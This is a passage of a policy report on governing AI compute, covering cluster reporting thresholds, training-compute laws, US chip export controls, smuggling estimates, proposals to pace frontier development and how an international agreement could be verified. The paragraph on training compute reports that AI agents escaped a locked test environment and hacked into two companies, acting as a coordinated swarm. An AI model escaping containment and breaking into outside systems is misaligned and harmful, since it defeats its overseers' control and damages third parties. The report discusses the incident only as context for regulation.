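The order didn't specify which number format to use when counting operations. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* considered 16-bit the most likely, because AI companies usually reported performance that way. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so the limit corresponds to:

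10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) = about 101,000 H100s

At 1.275 kW of server power per chip and a PUE of 1.2, those chips would need about 155 MW. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which halves the number of chips needed to reach the limit. Nvidia also advertises a speed "with sparsity", which assumes the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Using that figure halves the number again.

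| Way of counting | H100s at the limit | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 155 MW |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 77 MW |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 25,300 | 39 MW |

The proposed rule excluded sparsity but didn't specify whether to use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. This matters more now because Epoch AI believes most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers. A future rule could remove the ambiguity by naming a number format or expressing the limit in H100-equivalents.

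The limit also does not correspond to a fixed amount of power. Equipment with the computing capacity of 101,000 H100s would draw about 85 MW at the efficiency of Colossus 2, but about 210 MW at that of Huawei's Horinger site. A government that looked only for sites above 150 MW would miss some efficient clusters over the limit and include some less efficient ones under it.

### Sites above the limit in 2026

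When the Commerce Department published its proposal in September 2024, the largest known site, xAI's Colossus, was 1% below the limit by the 16-bit calculation.

By the end of May 2026, 22 of the 56 sites in Epoch AI's June table had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projected that about a dozen more would reach that size by early December, bringing the total to about 33. At 8-bit precision, the May count would have been 32.

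The number for late 2026 could be too high or too low. Some projects may be late, as many of the largest sites have been. But the database had grown to 99 sites by late November, so the June table probably omits some that would qualify. One site may also contain several clusters with no fast connection between them, and the original order would have counted each separately.

Twenty of the 22 sites were in the United States, and only eight companies owned the chips there: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, SpaceXAI, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Oracle. A reporting rule would therefore still affect few companies, although the number of sites has grown quickly. Regulators might eventually want to raise the limit to concentrate on the largest clusters. A cluster at the limit would have been about as powerful as the largest known site in September 2024, but would have had only 7% of the capacity of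 Colossus 2 by November 2026.

### Reporting duties now

Since 2025, federal policy in the United States has focused on models. Executive Order 14409 lets developers voluntarily submit frontier models for cybersecurity tests before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. At the start of August, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The tracker covers selected topics, but no federal duty to report clusters appears to have replaced the one in Biden's order.

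Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed several energy and environmental reporting rules. The *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026), introduced in the House on 30 July, would order a federal survey of data centres' resource use. A Senate bill would make operators report to the state where they have a data centre. Another House bill, *HR 8488* (FastDemocracy, 2026), would require AI data centre developers to disclose information before they build.

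Grid rules already provide some of this information. In Texas, for example, disclosure rules apply to new customers of 75 MW or more. A cluster at the 10^20 limit would need more than 75 MW even with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, so it would be hard to connect one to the Texas grid without the authorities knowing. They might still not learn which chips it contained.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy performance each year. That threshold is less than 1% of the power of a cluster at the American limit, so the directive covers far more than AI supercomputers. It exempts data centres used only for defence or civil protection, and the public can see only combined figures. The reports can help officials find sites that use a lot of power, but they don't identify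 who trains models there. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems, doesn't require owners to register clusters.

### Commercial secrets and smaller sites

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Competitors can use the amount of compute behind a model to work out how much they would have to spend to match it, and details of a building's layout could help an attacker. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collected records would be an attractive target for spies. Staff who left the regulator for a competing company could also take valuable knowledge with them.

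The Commerce Department recognised that the reports would be extremely sensitive. Under the Defense Production Act it would have had to keep them confidential, unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defence. Legal protection doesn't prevent theft, so a regulator also needs good computer security and should collect only the information it will use. A cluster's location and approximate power are often already visible, so reporting them would reveal little to a determined competitor. Information about customers and their work needs much stronger protection.

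Regulators might learn something about how a cluster is used without seeing the data or the model. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and a total that is too low can rule out a large training run. Network traffic is another clue because inference needs a constant connection to users, while training mostly uses data stored on site. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that chips could keep secure logs, which a developer could later use to prove how much computing a run used. These methods need more research before an international agreement could depend on them.

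Smaller sites probably hold most of the AI compute missing from Epoch AI's database, and they are harder to find from outside. Most of them probably serve ordinary customers, but a developer could also split a training run among several sites. The largest distributed runs would still be conspicuous. In Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW run, each of the 23 sites would draw hundreds of megawatts and exceed the 10^20 limit on its own. A run as large as the frontier runs of 2024 would be much easier to miss if a developer spread it over many ordinary-looking buildings. To detect one, a government would probably need chip suppliers' sales records and cloud companies' usage reports as well as satellite images.

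## Using compute to restrict or slow AI development

A government that knows where the large clusters are can try to influence what their owners do. It can attach legal duties to large training runs, control who buys chips, set conditions on land and electricity, or stop a run. By late 2026 the European Union and two American states had adopted thresholds for training compute, and the United States had been restricting exports of AI chips for four years. People still disagreed about whether any regulator should be able to stop a training run.

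### Duties above a training threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

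California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. Congress has debated overriding such state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

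These laws let a developer use any amount of compute for a training run, as long as it carries out the duties they impose.

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s take about a month to reach California's threshold. Colossus 2 had nearly 15 times as much computing capacity in November 2026, so it would reach it in two days if its owner used the whole site.

| Training compute | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
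|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 2.9 days | 4.7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 29 days | 2 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 145 days | 10 days |

This speed matters if a regulator wants to act before training ends. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. In two weeks, Colossus 2 could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's entire training run used. To review a run before it starts, a regulator would need to hear about it during planning.

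A fixed threshold also becomes a less reliable measure of capability as training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold. Meanwhile, better chips make it cheaper to cross the threshold. A 10^26 FLOP run costs about $225 million on H100-class chips, but would cost about $30 million in five years if computing per dollar kept improving by 49% a year. The threshold would then cover many more companies but still miss some models as capable as those legislators were worried about when they set it.

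Legislators anticipated part of this problem. The Commission can change the EU threshold or designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, and California must review its definitions every year. But the largest training runs are growing while the compute needed for a dangerous ability is falling, so no single threshold can track both. A threshold works best as an easy way to decide which models to test, and tests are then needed to determine whether those models are dangerous.

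Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do when its owner runs many copies of it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a swarm in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The same model working alone would have had the same training compute. California's threshold includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run, but none of the three laws counts inference. A regulator could address this by requiring developers to test models in the large groups in which they will run.

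There is little evidence yet that thresholds have changed how developers behave. The largest companies had published safety frameworks before the laws required them, and the Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months.

### The American chip controls

Export controls restrict compute more directly, by requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to certain countries. The American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

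The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, and the department tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then produced the H20, which complied with the new limits. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory, which China needs to make its own AI chips, to the restrictions.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

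Policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. The US government required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and relaxed the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports itself. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. McGuire criticises this decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit* and argues for keeping the controls. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

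Deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips to China were still negligible in July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August, China began to admit H200s case by case. Each approved company reportedly had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

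Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in its third quarter, then said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). H100s in some smuggling cases were valued at $25,000 each. At that price, the quarter's sales would be about 96,000 chips. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so one quarter of legal sales may have given Chinese companies about as much computing capacity as the first Colossus had in 2024.

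### Closing the remote-access gap

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. A rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now restricts this. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on chip shipments.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. As Morrison Foerster explains, access becomes significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is:

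990 × 16 = 15,840

The limit therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840). The result is almost the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long. The limit thus avoids the ambiguity over number formats in the 2023 American reporting rule. It is also far lower, since a customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

The rule adds together the computing that a customer uses at linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting chips among several buildings. Sites that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly because of smuggling, but exempts many sales to American companies there.

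Enforcement will depend on what data-centre owners know about their customers. A Chinese company might rent chips through a subsidiary or a reseller whose ownership is hard to trace. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs "know your customer" rules, like those banks follow, to find out how Chinese companies use American chips.

### China's compute gap and smuggled chips

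According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If it could use only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

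The controls explain only part of the gap. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and China has turned away some of the chips it was allowed to buy. But the memory shortage is strong evidence that controls on components slow Chinese production, because Huawei has customers and factories but still can't finish enough chips.

Smuggling reduces the effect of export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute, but less than half the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026.

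The researchers made two estimates, one from each end of the trade. For the supply end, they added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were missing or diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly half of these came from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. They reduced the total to allow for false or unproven allegations, then raised it to include undetected smuggling, because they thought investigators had probably found about a quarter of all smuggled chips. Their median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

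For the other end, they estimated the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China and how many chips each sold. Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands. This method gave an estimate of 700,000 chips. The two estimates overlap, but both may draw on some of the same chips and news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The detection rate is also partly a guess, based on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud.

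Other evidence also suggests that chip smuggling into China is large. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 (CNAS, 2025), close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 169,000. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

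The largest known failure of the controls involved chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC made about three million of them for a Chinese company acting on behalf of Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts their computing power as equal to that of about one million H100s, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips. But Huawei still needed scarce memory to turn the dies into working processors.

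Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls gave up a valuable market. Critics also expect them to speed up China's development of its own chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But this happened partly because Nvidia's legal sales stopped, and Huawei's total output remains small. For the next few years, the controls will probably deny China more compute than they cause it to produce. This could change around 2030 if Chinese memory factories expand as planned.

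Export controls affect who gets compute more than they reduce the world's total. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it can't sell to Chinese companies. The controls therefore slow Chinese developers but may slightly speed up their American competitors.

### Conditions on land, permits and electricity

Governments already use their control over land, permits and grid connections to speed up data-centre construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to simplify environmental reviews for large data centres and offer federal land for them. A government could limit faster approval to companies that protect their models from theft or submit them for safety tests.

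The United States came close to making AI safety work a condition of access to data-centre sites. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the energy and defence departments to lease federal sites for AI data centres. The leases were to require security measures and work on evaluating the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before any developer had built a data centre under it. No government appears to have made AI safety tests a condition of a permit or a power supply since then.

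A government could impose conditions on AI development more easily through leases of federal land than through ordinary permits, because a landlord can put many kinds of conditions in a lease. An official who issues air permits normally has authority only over pollution, so a court might strike down a permit condition that required testing an AI model. A legislature could give a regulator wider powers. Texas already requires that utilities be able to cut power to new large data centres during grid emergencies. The equipment for switching off a cluster therefore exists there, but the law provides for its use only to protect the grid.

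Political interest in permits has so far come mainly from concern about the sites themselves. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that support for a moratorium on data centres was becoming mainstream among House Democrats in July 2026. A moratorium would slow the growth of compute in the United States, but it would treat careful and careless developers alike. It would also leave existing clusters running and make them more valuable.

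Whether companies would accept safety conditions depends on how long they would be delayed. An idle 1 GW site costs its owner about $21 million a day, so a 60-day safety review that held up a finished site would cost $1.3 billion, about 3% of the cost of building and equipping it. A federal site that offered power six months earlier would save the company about $3.8 billion, so the company should accept the review in return for the site. It would probably refuse conditions without a clear time limit.

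Companies could also build in other countries. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5 GW campus, and Saudi Arabia has its own large projects. These countries offer money, land and energy, and their governments can approve a site quickly. The Gulf projects show that companies would have somewhere to go, but the American government supported the projects, so they are not evidence that companies went there to escape regulation.

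The United States could limit such moves through its chip controls. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so a company that left to avoid an American safety condition might face the same condition on its chip licence. Another risk of moving to the Gulf is a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which Epoch AI warned in April 2026 could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

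Cities and states have much less leverage than the federal government. After Tucson rejected Project Blue, its developer kept the same site, which was outside the city limits. A state acting alone to impose strict conditions would probably lose projects to its neighbours, although companies can't move the largest sites once they have built them.

### Proposals to delay or block training

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies issued a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted to be able to slow the whole industry down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan 2026, *More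 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324.

Amodei went further in September, calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he proposed a law for frontier developers. It would require outside testing, risk assessments when a company begins training a frontier model, and evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. Governments could also block releases or training runs "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Officials would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

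Amodei also wants a waiting period before developers can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, say it would last 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it would be infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

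Companies could keep installing chips during a waiting period. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would grow by about 22% in 60 days and 34% in 90. Developers could then start a larger training run than they could have before the wait. The delay would still serve its purpose of giving them time to study the newest model.

It would also be difficult to enforce by monitoring data centres. A model that helps to design its successor is doing inference, which from outside looks much like answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside the company could check the researchers' records to see which model they were using. Amodei calls such access the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Compute monitoring would be more useful for finding large, undeclared training runs.

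No country had adopted this plan by early December 2026. AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement since Amodei's first essay. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

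Voluntary limits have had a modest effect. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year. A company can delay one model while speeding up overall, so a single delay is poor evidence that the industry is slowing down.

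### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. He argues that large laboratories can easily absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if they sell only one family of models, but that businesses adapting many small models for their own use could not.

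A compute threshold addresses much of this objection. A company that spends $225 million on one training run can afford a safety audit, and one that adapts a small model for its own staff would use far less than 10^26 FLOP. California also applies its strictest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a threshold would exempt smaller models, including ones that anyone can download and modify. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about such models because users can remove their safeguards.

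The charge is harder to dismiss for limits on the pace of development. If every company has to wait, the leader can keep its lead with less effort. In the September essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. A smaller rival could reasonably object to preserving that advantage. Lawmakers could reduce it by applying the wait only to models well beyond the existing frontier, so that companies behind the frontier could still catch up.

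### What an international agreement would need to check

A limit in one country could let another take the lead. Anthropic has suggested a global agreement to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Each side would need convincing evidence that the other had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that Anthropic's suggestion was not a genuine call to slow down.

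Inspectors can count chips, as they can count missiles. Unlike a missile, though, the same chip can serve different purposes, such as training a forbidden model or filtering spam, so monitors would have to check more than the number of chips.

| What monitors need to know | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips each country has | Factory output, sales records, customs data | Smuggled chips and secret production |
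| Where the chips are | Declarations, satellite images, electricity records, inspections | Small sites in ordinary buildings |
| What the chips are doing | Usage records, network traffic, secure logs on the chips | Unproven methods and commercial secrets |

The number of chips in China is too uncertain for such an agreement today. At 40% utilisation, a developer could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s, which would draw around 44 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the gap between those figures is about 45 times the number of chips the developer would need. China would have to declare its chips and let inspectors compare the declaration with factory and sales records. The United States would have to accept similar inspections of American companies, whose clusters contain valuable secrets.

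A higher limit would be easier to verify. A training run of 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would need about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, more than China's total stock at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's central estimate. Monitors could miss tens of thousands of chips and still be confident that nobody had done such a run. But a limit that high would allow runs 20 times as large as Grok 4's, so the two governments would have to choose between a strict limit and one they could verify.

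An equal limit on training would restrict American companies first because they have more compute, so China might welcome it, while the United States would be reluctant to give up its lead. Amodei proposes to seek cooperation with China while keeping the chip controls. Keeping the controls would preserve the American advantage but give China less reason to admit inspectors. So far the two governments have taken a much smaller step. Amodei's November essay mentions a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after a state visit in September.

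### Split training runs and concentrated power

Developers could evade most compute limits by splitting a training run across many sites. The 29,000 H100s in the example could sit in 29 buildings with 1,000 each. Each building would draw about 1.5 MW, no more than many ordinary data centres. Training would be somewhat slower, and the developer would need more staff, any of whom could expose the plan.

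Laws can easily cover a training run divided among data centres. The EU and state thresholds count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, and the new export rule combines linked data centres. Detecting such a run is harder. Sales records, usage records and whistleblowers should work fairly well against a company that bought its chips legally, but would work badly against a government that was hiding chips to evade an international agreement.

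Control over compute can also concentrate power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This happened without any licensing requirement for training, so regulation is not the main cause. But rules enforced through a few large owners make governments depend on those companies, and may give the companies a say in which competitors can rent chips. The new export rule's exemption for American companies also favours them over local data-centre operators in Malaysia or Brazil.

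A government that can block training could abuse that power by favouring its allies or keeping the most capable systems for itself. Officials can quickly change their decisions about who gets chips, as they did with the H200 licences. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but a regulator might not be able to explain a decision in public without revealing how to misuse the model. Courts or legislators with access to the secret evidence would have to check such decisions, and they would need technical staff who did not work for the AI companies.
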